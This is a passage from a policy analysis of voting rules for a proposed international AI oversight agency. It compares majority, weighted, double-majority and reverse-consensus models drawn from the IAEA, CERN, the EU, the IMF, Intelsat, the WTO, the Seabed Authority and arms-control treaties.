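The closest existing equivalent to the ISIA Council is the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The General Conference, where all member states sit, elects 22 of the Board's 35 members for two-year terms under a regional formula. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 each year. Under the IAEA Statute, these are the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in any of eight regions not represented among the ten. The leading nuclear states therefore always have a seat, but none of them has a veto.

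States have fought over seats on the Board from the start. Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026) recounts that in the 1956 negotiations Israel called the selection method "tortuous", while India warned that domination by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". The Board has since grown from 23 members to 35, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), but an amendment on its composition adopted in 1999 has still not taken effect. Two thirds of all member states must formally accept such an amendment. A body that votes by majority can therefore act quickly on the matters before it but be unable for decades to change which states vote.

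The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* give each member one vote and require a simple majority for most decisions. The Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget, appoint the Director General, reopen a decision within four months or change its own rules. Abstentions do not count, so a resolution could in principle pass by two votes to one. Findings that a state has broken its obligations are not on the two-thirds list, so the Board can make them by simple majority, a lower threshold than it needs to set the budget.

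IAEA members prefer not to vote. In the General Conference, they try to adopt resolutions by consensus and vote only if that fails (VCDNP, 2024). The Board has a similar habit, and in 2017 it reappointed Director General Yukiya Amano without a vote (The Japan Times, 2017). In his first election, in 2009, Amano fell one vote short of two thirds (Electricity Forum, *IAEA fails to elect new head*), and the Board started again with a new list of candidates (Los Angeles Times, *Nuclear watchdog agency fails to elect new chief*). The ISIA draft sets the same threshold for its own Director-General, so that appointment could be delayed in the same way.

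Iran has divided the Board more often than it could agree. The table shows eight of the resulting votes.

| Date | What the resolution did | For | Against | Abstained or did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| June 2022 | Called on Iran to meet its legal obligations | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2022 | Called for action "without delay" | 26 | 2 | 7 |
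| June 2024 | Called for full cooperation with an investigation | 20 | 2 | 13 |
| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | Demanded full compliance with inspections | 19 | 3 | 13 |
| June 2026 | Demanded access to sites and data on uranium stocks | 21 | 3 | 11 |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 9 |

The IAEA (2005) published the first of these counts. For later votes, diplomats often gave reporters the numbers after closed meetings. The two counts from 2022 appear in La Prensa Latina's *IAEA board adopts 1st resolution since 2020 critical of Iran* and in a note by Crisis Group, and the 2024 count appears in Dawn. MyJoyOnline reported the June 2025 count, Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* gives the November 2025 count, and Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*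 (2026) gives the June 2026 count. The most recent count is in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The Board also passed resolutions on Iran in 2006, 2009, 2011, 2012, 2020 and November 2024.

A consensus rule would have blocked every resolution in the table, and a veto for Russia and China would have blocked all those since 2022. Under the actual rule, none came close to failing. Even in June 2025, the 19 votes in favour outnumbered the votes against by more than six to one, but they came from only 54% of the Board. If the rule had required two thirds of all members, or 24 votes, only the two resolutions of 2022 would have passed. An AI agreement would therefore need to choose its rule on abstentions as carefully as its threshold, particularly since many governments would rather abstain than offend either Washington or Beijing.

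States outvoted on the IAEA Board tend to dispute its authority. After the September 2026 vote, Iran's mission complained that the Board had adopted a political resolution "nonconsensually". Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the decision risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The complaint is self-interested but has some basis. *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* (Rauf, 2024) criticised the Board for factionalism and a lack of technical focus on several issues besides Iran. A majority vote decides what the organisation will do without persuading the losing side that the evidence was sound.

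### What a Board finding can compel

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it must call on the state to correct the non-compliance and must report the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still fails to act, the Board can suspend the agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of nuclear materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

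The Board cannot send inspectors in by force or impose economic sanctions. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, and Western governments were still asking for access that November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

The IAEA Board has a duty to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it can delay. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and did not report it until September 2026, because reporting took a separate resolution. Majority voting means no state can veto the Board's finding, but any of the Security Council's five permanent members can still veto the penalties. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. The Arms Control Association considers action unlikely after the 2026 report,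 because Russia and China opposed the report and can veto any measure.

The ISIA Council would have more formal power, since it could order a state to surrender its AI hardware. It would still need other governments to carry out the order.

### The CERN Council and its largest contributors

Large states can also use money to resist a majority. The founding Convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote in the Council, however much it pays. Most decisions require a simple majority. The budget requires two thirds of the states voting, and appointing a Director-General requires two thirds of all members. Admitting a new member requires unanimity, and an amendment to the Convention takes effect only once every member has accepted it. In practice, the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can.

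Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's budget, but the Convention gives it no more votes than Estonia. The history of the Large Hadron Collider suggests that Germany has more influence than its vote alone gives it. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 member states, well over two thirds, supported building the collider, but the Council did not approve it. Germany and the United Kingdom wanted France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory and benefit most from its spending, to pay more. The Council approved the collider that December, after the two hosts had agreed to pay more.

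CERN is deciding whether to build a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, the Future Circular Collider. It would need a 91-kilometre tunnel, and its first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. Physicists in each country submit their views to a European Strategy Group, which recommended the collider in December 2025. The Council planned to update its strategy in May 2026 and to decide on construction around 2028. The group's recommendation does not commit any government to pay, and an official from Germany's research ministry said in 2024 that the plan was unaffordable.

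The largest contributors therefore seem to hold something close to a veto over expensive new projects. They would have less power to block a compute cap, which costs little to adopt, but the inspectors would still need salaries. The ISIA draft would base members' contributions on the UN scale, under which the United States and China together pay about two fifths of the regular budget. Either could lose a vote and then leave the inspectors short of money by withholding its contribution.

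The IAEA has a partial remedy for this. A member normally loses its vote once it owes two years' contributions. Ynetnews reported that one Board member could not vote on Iran in June 2026 because of arrears. But losing its vote might not matter to a great power that expects to be outvoted anyway.

### Counting the members twice

A double majority protects large states without giving any of them a veto. In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws. A proposal from the European Commission normally needs the support of 55% of the states (at least 15), which must together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Any 13 states can block it, as can four or more states with more than 35% of the population.

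Germany has about 19% of the EU's population, France 15% and Italy 13%. Together they hold 47%, far more than the 35% population threshold, but they cannot block a law without a fourth state. Malta, with about 0.1%, would be enough. The thirteen smallest states can also block a law by number alone, although they have less than a tenth of the population.

Applied worldwide, the same thresholds would help some AI powers far more than others. China and India each have between 17% and 18% of the world's people, so together they could form a blocking minority with two modest-sized partners. The United States, with about 4%, would need many more partners. It would probably insist that the second count measure something other than population, such as compute or money.

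The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals, also uses a double majority. Under Article 2, member states can adjust the timetable for any chemical the treaty already controls. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, an adjustment passes with two thirds of the states voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

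About 50 of the treaty's 198 parties count as developed. If every party voted, about 25 developed countries, only an eighth of the membership, could therefore block an adjustment.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never had to use its qualified-majority vote. In 2007, for example, they agreed by consensus to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, by ten years. The possibility of a vote may have made consensus easier, because a state holding out for a concession knows that the others can outvote it. But since no vote has been held, we can't tell from this record how a major power would react to losing one.

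The procedure is a promising model for lowering a compute cap, since governments could agree once on the kind of limit and then tighten the number without ratifying a new treaty each time. But it would have to move faster. A proposal circulates for six months before the meeting, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the official notice. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would drop by about two thirds before the stricter cap applied.

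### Whether a majority can bind a great power

The main objection to majority voting is that the United States or China could ignore a vote it lost, or refuse to join. By 2022, the IAEA had recorded six cases of non-compliance (VCDNP, 2022), and none involved a great power. If either country stayed out, the result could be worse than giving both a veto.

Defenders of majority voting can reply that defiance is still riskier for a state that has lost a vote. Without a vote, a dispute over a training run is one rival's accusation against another, and other governments can stay out of it. After a formal finding, they have a legal reason to act and an excuse to give when the accused state threatens them. This argument is strongest where a great power depends on imports. Under Article VI of the ISIA draft, before the agency lets a state buy chip-making equipment, it must weigh the risk that the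 state will leave the treaty. It would normally refuse sales to states outside the treaty.

No country makes the most advanced AI chips entirely by itself. One Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest features, and much of the specialised memory comes from South Korea. A great power that defied the agency could go on training with the chips it already had, but it would struggle to replace or add to them. How much the vote hindered that power would depend on which states had cast it, and eight votes that included the Netherlands and South Korea could hinder it more than twelve that did not.

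## The case for weighted votes

Weighted voting gives more votes to states that contribute more money, own more chips or have more capable AI. It would formalize the extra influence of chip-making countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea in an agreement's rules.

The strongest argument for weighted votes is that the leading AI states need an agreement least and can damage it most by staying out. With one vote each, they would probably refuse to join, or join and ignore the votes they lost. If a state's votes roughly matched its real power, it would lose mainly when many other capable states opposed it, which is also when defying the result would hurt it most. The count would then predict fairly well who would win if the dispute went further, so the losing side would have less reason to escalate.

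Weights also give negotiators more room to compromise than vetoes do, because a state either has a veto or lacks one, while its share of the votes can be adjusted in small steps. For example, a reluctant government that was offered 10% of the votes might accept 12%.

### How the IMF counts votes

The best-known weighted voting system belongs to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments. Each of its 191 members pays in a sum called its quota. The IMF uses a formula to guide the size of each quota, weighting GDP at 50%, openness to trade and finance at 30%, economic variability at 15% and foreign reserves at 5%.

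Each IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) in its quota. Every member also gets the same number of "basic votes", which together make up about 5.5% of the total. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes. Its quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, so the other 1,452 must be basic votes. The United States gets the same 1,452 basic votes, plus some 830,000 for its quota of about 83 billion SDRs.

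Basic votes at the IMF make up a third of Ethiopia's total and less than 0.2% of the United States'. They originally made up 11.3% of all votes. The Bretton Woods Project's *Civil society calls for a meaningful quota reform* (2023) asked for a share of at least 20%, the level at the Asian Development Bank.

The IMF decides most questions by a simple majority of votes. Suspending a member's voting rights takes 70% of all voting power, and changing quotas or expelling a member takes 85%. Amending the IMF's charter takes 85% of the votes and three fifths of the members. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists the United States at 16.53%, Japan at 6.16% and China at 6.09%. The United States is the only member with more than 15%, so it is the only one that can block amendments and quota changes by itself.

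### A reform that waited for Congress

In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double quotas and shift about 6% of quota shares, mostly towards large emerging economies. The United States had little to lose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015), its share of the votes would fall slightly and it would keep its veto. Its total financial commitment would not grow, because the money for its larger quota would come out of a separate credit line.

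But the package included a charter amendment, which could not reach 85% of the votes without the United States. American law requires Congress to authorise any change in the US quota, and the Obama administration asked for approval in three successive budget requests. In spring 2014 the Senate's version of a bill to aid Ukraine included IMF funding, but legislators removed it before the bill passed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), some opponents feared that a larger voice for emerging economies would move the IMF's policies further from those of rich countries. Congress finally approved the package in a general spending bill in December 2015, and the amendment took effect on 26 January 2016.

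The other members of the IMF waited five years for Congress to approve a reform that cut the American voting share from 16.74% to 16.53%. Congress was occupied with other business and never voted the reform down, but the old shares stayed in force until it acted. If an AI agreement gave the United States a blocking share, and American law sent each decision to Congress, a proposal to lower a compute cap could stall in the same way.

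An IMF quota increase is again waiting for US consent. In December 2023 the members agreed to raise all quotas by 50%, in proportion to existing shares, so this time no member's voting share would change. The increase takes effect only when members with 85% of the votes have ratified it (Tran, *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform*, 2024). By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*, 2025). The United States holds about 17%, so its consent alone would have been enough to reach the threshold.

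The IMF has repeatedly extended the deadline, and in May 2026 it moved the date to 15 November. Lawder reported that in March Congress left the increase out of the Treasury's spending bill. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to get the increase approved, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

Redistributing the votes is harder still. An earlier IMF review ended in 2020 with no change because the United States opposed one. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* cites reports that the formula used in 2010 would now raise China's share by over 7 percentage points and lower the United States' share by about 2.5. That would leave the United States with about 14%, too little to block anything alone. Members have agreed to develop a new formula, but in April the IMF (2026) published principles that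 call for gradual reform and no "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

So the weights fall behind the power they are supposed to reflect, and the state with the most to lose from an update can veto it. At the IMF this gap has taken decades to develop, but a state's share of the world's advanced chips could change a great deal in two or three years.

### How Intelsat's shares changed

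Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, handled this better. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, recounts that the Americans had a large enough technical lead to build a network alone, but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and goodwill in developing countries. They kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because they expected developing countries to demand one vote per nation.

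Votes on Intelsat's governing committee were based on each member's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Its share shrank as countries joined, but newcomers could hold no more than 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

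Under a simple majority rule, the United States' share would have made every other member's vote worthless. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If the committee had still not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%. Those three countries could then supply the needed votes, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

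A voting threshold that falls with time could be useful in an AI agreement, but only for lowering a compute cap, where it would prevent a state from stalling a reduction for long. If it also applied to raising the cap, a government that wanted a risky run could wait out its opponents.

The 1964 Intelsat agreements were explicitly temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States accepted a later renegotiation in exchange for a quick deal on good terms. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the satellite system. They also added an assembly in which each country had one vote.

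The United States therefore gave up a majority that it could have defended for much longer, but by then it had settled the choice it cared about most, the type of satellite. A state that leads in AI might offer the same trade, giving up its majority later, but all the dangerous decisions could fall in the early period. Forethought adds that if the American lead in AI grows, the United States may see no reason to promise a smaller share later.

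### Voting weight and voting power

A state with 40% of the votes doesn't necessarily have 40% of the influence. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a member's influence by counting the possible groups of supporters in which it is decisive. A member is decisive in a group if the proposal passes with that member's votes and fails without them. Its index is its count divided by the sum of these counts for all members.

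If the five states from the opening example have votes in proportion to their budget contributions, and a proposal needs more than 50 of the 100 votes, State A can win with B alone, with C alone, or with D and E together. The other four can win without A only if they all agree. Across all possible groups, A is decisive 12 times, B and C 4 times each, and D and E twice each, for a total of 24.

| State | Votes | Power if a proposal needs more than 50 votes | Power if it needs at least 70 |
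|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| B | 25 | 16.7% | 30% |
| C | 15 | 16.7% | 10% |
| D | 10 | 8.3% | 10% |
| E | 10 | 8.3% | 10% |

Under the lower threshold, B pays far more than C but has exactly the same power, because any group that needs one of them could use the other instead. Raising the threshold to 70 gives A a veto but lowers its index, because the index measures both the ability to block proposals and the ability to get them passed, and A now finds the second harder. A government should prefer the higher threshold if it mainly wants to prevent scale-up and the lower one if it mainly wants its own runs approved.

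Researchers have found that voting power also differs from voting weight at the IMF. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) describes a proposed change under which 38 countries would lose voting weight but gain power, as measured by the Banzhaf index. It also cites Leech's finding that the United States has much more power than its share of the votes suggests, and that this power declines steeply as the required majority rises.

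The index treats every group of members as equally likely. Real governments vote with their allies, and sometimes trade their votes for aid or loans, so the index is a better guide to what a rule makes possible than to what will happen. It is most informative in extreme cases. If A had 52 votes and a proposal needed a simple majority, A's index would be 100% and every other member's would be zero.

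### Forethought's 52 per cent

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes something close to that case. It describes a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people. It is the most detailed plan for weighted voting on AI so far, though its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

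The project would have nine founders. Five are in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Voting power would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves would share 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, which would get profits but no votes.

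Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do this together, and so could the four chip-supplying countries. The United States could block a major decision alone, because all other members combined hold at most 48% of the votes.

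Approving a larger training run does not appear to be a major decision. Under the treaty text appended to the proposal, a member needs the project's approval to train above 10^27 FLOP and must accept checks that the model can't meaningfully automate AI research. The text's list of major decisions includes choosing the company that builds the AGI, constraining the values it is trained to follow, deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The list does not include approving runs above the threshold, changing the threshold or funding the project's own runs, which Forethought wants to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

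All other decisions need only a simple majority, so on this reading the United States could approve any scale-up alone, and no one could approve one without it. Two details limit this power slightly. In the text, major decisions "include" those listed, so members might argue that a very large run is also one. They must also agree by two thirds on a responsible scaling policy, which sets safety conditions for continuing to train more capable models. A strict policy could bind the United States, but members would apparently decide by simple majority whether a particular run met its conditions.

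Even the two-thirds requirement may not restrain the United States. If companies bought the entire 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of that would be 52/77, or 67.5%, slightly more than two thirds. The 10% for cooperating countries may not carry votes either, because the treaty text lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

| Equity that carries no votes | US share of the votes | What the US needs from others for two thirds |
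|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 14.7 of the other 48 points |
| The 10% for cooperating countries | 57.8% | 8 of the other 38 points |
| The 23% for sale, if companies buy it all | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Both | 77.6% | Nothing |

The United States reaches two thirds of the votes once 22% of the equity carries no votes. If the cooperating countries had no votes, companies would have to buy only 12 of the 23 percentage points of equity on sale for this to happen.

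The treaty text doesn't specify whether equity without votes counts towards the total. Excluding it seems more natural, and favours the United States, because the text requires two thirds of the "vote share" and a company that cannot vote has no vote share. If the equity did count, the United States would still need 14.7 points, and the other eight founders could block a major decision with their 15.

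This would matter less if six founders also had to agree, as the body of the proposal requires. The treaty text leaves that requirement out, probably by oversight. Without it, the United States alone could decide when to deploy a model and which values to give it, and could amend the treaty. The text postpones a permanent settlement until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first, so the project would probably make its most dangerous decisions under these rules.

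Forethought also proposes physical checks. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches for them. If a leader could use a switch alone, each founder would have an asymmetric veto, much as approvers would under the chip locks described earlier. New Zealand could then stop a run that the United States had approved with its 52%. If the leaders had to act together, the protection would depend on how many had to agree, which the proposal doesn't specify.

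Forethought would also encrypt the model weights, if that proves technically feasible, and divide them among the nine founders so that six would have to agree to decrypt them. This might prevent one country from seizing a finished model, but it wouldn't obviously stop a country from training a new one from scratch. The treaty text mentions neither the kill switches nor the encryption.

The simplest fix would be to restore the founders' vote and add training runs above the threshold to the list of major decisions. Any four founders could then block a scale-up. Forethought would leave most decisions to the United States because it thinks the country would otherwise be less likely to join, and that may be right. But under that arrangement, the allies would help pay for the project, and their votes could never change the decision on whether to train the next model.

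### Votes as a prize for racing

Weighting votes by AI capability could reward the behaviour the agreement is supposed to restrain. Suppose state A has 40 of the world's 100 units of AI computing power, and votes follow computing power. If A doubles its stock while the others add none, it has 80 units out of 140, or 57% of the votes, and no longer needs anyone's support. Every other state has a reason to build faster to prevent this.

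Drafters could avoid the problem by fixing the weights on the day the agreement begins, but the weights would then stop matching power, as the IMF's have. They could cap each state's share, as Intelsat eventually did, so that a state at the cap would gain no votes from more chips. Or they could base votes on payments to the agreement's budget, since paying for more inspectors is a fairly harmless way to compete for influence. The last option seems best, although a rich state could buy control unless shares were also capped.

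Weighting votes by capability gives the most say to the governments with the strongest reason to accept the risk, because they expect to own the resulting models. Defenders can answer that these governments understand the technology best, but their experts can advise a technical body without the governments having extra votes.

### States with few votes or none

The IMF's record suggests that poorer countries will resent a weighted system even after decades of reform. African Union members together hold 5.2% of IMF quotas, less than a third of the American share, according to T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF*. *Voting Share Reform at the IMF* found that developing countries outside Brazil, Russia, India and China lost three percentage points of voting share under reforms meant to give emerging economies a larger voice. The G-24, a group of developing countries, has complained that this under-representation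 undermines the IMF's "legitimacy and credibility", according to Boston University (2025).

Forethought concedes that the founding group it proposes is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control. It offers other countries mostly material benefits, such as profits and cheap access to models, along with a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These would do little for a country worried about a catastrophic accident, because it would still have no say over the risk.

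The IMF's rule for amendments is more useful to excluded states. An amendment needs the approval of three fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes, so any 77 of the 191 members can block one, however small they are. A similar double majority for raising a compute cap would let many weak states block scale-up together, while leaving routine business to the states that pay for it.

China is the more serious omission because the main argument for weighted votes is that they keep powerful states inside. Forethought assumes the United States would reject China as a founder, and its proposal would let China buy equity later. Even if China bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision without help, and the United States would still control all ordinary decisions. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival system in 1971. That system remained small, but China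 would be a far stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites.

Different weights could deal with this. Suppose the United States and China each held 34% of the votes and all other members shared 32%, with 70% needed to raise the compute cap and a simple majority to lower it. Either power could block scale-up, and the two together would still need some support from the rest to approve it. Neither could block a reduction alone, because its rival and the other members would have 66%. Both would have to give up a veto over changes they dislike, which the United States has guarded at the IMF, on a technology that matters more to them than IMF quotas.

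## The case for a default that stands unless states overturn it

An agreement can limit a state's power to block decisions, without changing anyone's votes, by letting the technical body's finding take effect on a fixed date unless the member states vote to set it aside. A government that dislikes the finding must then persuade others to overturn it, whereas under most voting rules it only has to keep them from approving it.

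Suppose the technical body reports that a run planned in State A is too dangerous. If the report needs every member's approval, A can keep the finding from ever gaining legal force by objecting or by repeatedly asking for more studies. Under reverse consensus, the finding binds A on the fixed date unless all the states agree to overturn it, so A would have to convince every other government that the experts are wrong.

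Governments also gain less from obstruction, because a government can only demand concessions in return for its consent if the others need that consent. Many governments would probably find it easier to let an unwelcome decision take effect than to vote for it in public.

### How the WTO stopped losing governments from blocking reports

The best-known example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which handles trade disputes among its 166 members. Before 1995, under an earlier trade agreement, the GATT, a panel of experts could rule on a complaint, but the ruling took effect only by consensus, so the losing government could block it.

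The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* reversed this. All members sit on a Dispute Settlement Body, which must take each of the steps below unless it decides by consensus not to.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a panel to hear the complaint | The second meeting with the request on its agenda |
| Adopt the panel's report | 60 days after members receive it, unless one side appeals |
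| Adopt the report on an appeal | 30 days after members receive it |
| Let the winner retaliate, for example with tariffs | 30 days after the loser's time to comply runs out |

On 24 November 2026, Brazil asked the WTO for a dispute panel on additional American duties of 25% and 12.5%. The United States objected, which was enough to block the request at that meeting, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, it will get its panel unless every member present, including Brazil, agrees to refuse one.

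The need for full agreement also protects WTO dispute reports. Members can reject a report only if the government that just won agrees, and they have never done so. Their power to overturn reports is therefore mostly theoretical. To make such a power usable, a drafter would have to exclude the winner from the count or accept less than full agreement.

### Mining plans that two thirds of states must reject

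The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, does not require full agreement. Its Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, reviews each plan of work that a mining company submits with a government's sponsorship. The treaty text published by the International Seabed Authority (2025) sets out the procedure after that review.

If the Commission recommends approval, the Authority's Council of 36 states must approve the plan unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's four voting chambers. The chambers consist of four large consumers or importers of the minerals, four of the biggest investors in seabed mining, four major exporters, and the developing countries elected to the other seats. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days.

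Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) worked out that 34 of the 36 governments could vote against a mine and still have to approve it. Two states in a four-member chamber can prevent a rejection, because the other two are not a majority of that chamber.

If the Commission recommends against a plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve it, but only by consensus or, failing that, by two thirds of the votes without a majority against in any chamber. The experts' recommendation therefore determines whether a plan's supporters or its opponents have to gather the votes.

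The original 1982 text made rejection harder still. If a member objected to a recommended plan and conciliation failed, the Council could reject the plan only by consensus, not counting the states that had applied or sponsored the applicant. This rule was still easier to use than the WTO's, because no state had to vote against its own project.

Negotiators in the early 1990s wanted to stop governments from shutting out a company that the experts had found qualified. They assumed that the Council would already have written the rules for judging applications, but it still has not done so for commercial mining. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) reported after the Council's March session that the mining code was unfinished and the Council had approved no commercial extraction. The July session did not settle the matter either, and some members want a pause until scientists know more,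 according to IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* (2026).

The gap became urgent when one member announced that it would sponsor a commercial application after July 2023, whether or not rules were in place. Without rules, the Commission would have had to invent its own standard, and the Council could hardly have overturned the result. Germany and the Netherlands proposed telling the Commission to report on any such application without making a recommendation. China and Norway objected that this would damage the Commission's independence. Pew Charitable Trusts replied that the treaty makes the Commission a subordinate organ of the Council and does not call it independent.

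In March 2023 the Council of the International Seabed Authority settled for stating that the Commission had no obligation to recommend approval or disapproval. The Authority's *Co-Facilitators' Briefing Note* (2023) records that delegates were also debating whether the Council could reject or postpone a pending plan at all.

An AI agreement would begin in much the same position, with no settled test of safety. If states adopted a reversed rule before they agreed on what "adequate" means, the technical body would write the standard as well as apply it. That might be acceptable for findings that block a run, but it is much harder to defend for findings that permit one.

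### Starting an inspection and stopping one

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless the 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it. The demand goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, and preparations start as soon as the Director-General has checked that the paperwork is complete. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes 31 votes, or three quarters of all its members. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state to be inspected can vote.

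The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires a state that wants an inspection to win support for it. According to the text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 Executive Council members vote for it within 96 hours. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

Suppose about three fifths of each council oppose an inspection. In the chemical weapons body, that is 25 of 41 votes, six short of the 31 needed to block the inspection. In the test-ban body, it is 31 of 51, which leaves the accuser with 20 votes when it needs 30 for the inspection to go ahead.

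The test-ban treaty changes its default once an inspection has begun. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members, at least 26, vote within 72 hours to end it. Twenty-two opponents are enough to prevent an inspection from starting but not to end one. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, the inspection stops unless two thirds of the Council vote against stopping. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a new majority vote in favour.

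An AI agreement could change defaults partway through in the same way. A training run would need votes to begin, but if the technical body saw alarming behaviour and ordered a pause, the pause would take effect at once and last until a large majority voted to lift it. Under MIRI's two-power draft, by contrast, either power could apparently veto such an order.

Neither inspection rule has been tested in practice. The test-ban treaty is not in force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. The chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997, but no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018, when they instead carried out air strikes after a chemical attack in Douma.

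A favourable default is not enough if a government has to trigger it. A government that publicly accuses another state strains relations between them, and may be embarrassed if the inspection finds nothing. In an AI agreement, it would be safer to let the technical body start an inspection itself.

### Penalties that take effect without a vote

In 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, the European Union adopted a reversed vote for some budget penalties to stop finance ministers from sparing one another's countries. If a euro country does not bring down an excessive deficit, the European Commission can recommend a fine, which takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries rejects it within ten days.

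The reversal applies only to the last step. Governments must first decide, by an ordinary qualified majority, that the country has failed to take effective action. They decided this about Spain and Portugal in July 2016. Both countries asked for leniency, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the governments let that recommendation stand. Making a recommendation harder to vote down does not protect the people who write it from pressure beforehand.

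A reversed rule had much more effect on Iran. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so they negotiated a "snapback" in Security Council Resolution 2231. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

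A Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. France, Britain or the United States could therefore bring the sanctions back over the objections of all fourteen other members, if a participant in the deal had given valid notice. Russia and China had counted on their vetoes to protect Iran, but a veto could not help them pass the resolution they now needed to keep the sanctions lifted.

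France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months for diplomacy also received four votes. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, three weeks before the snapback was due to expire.

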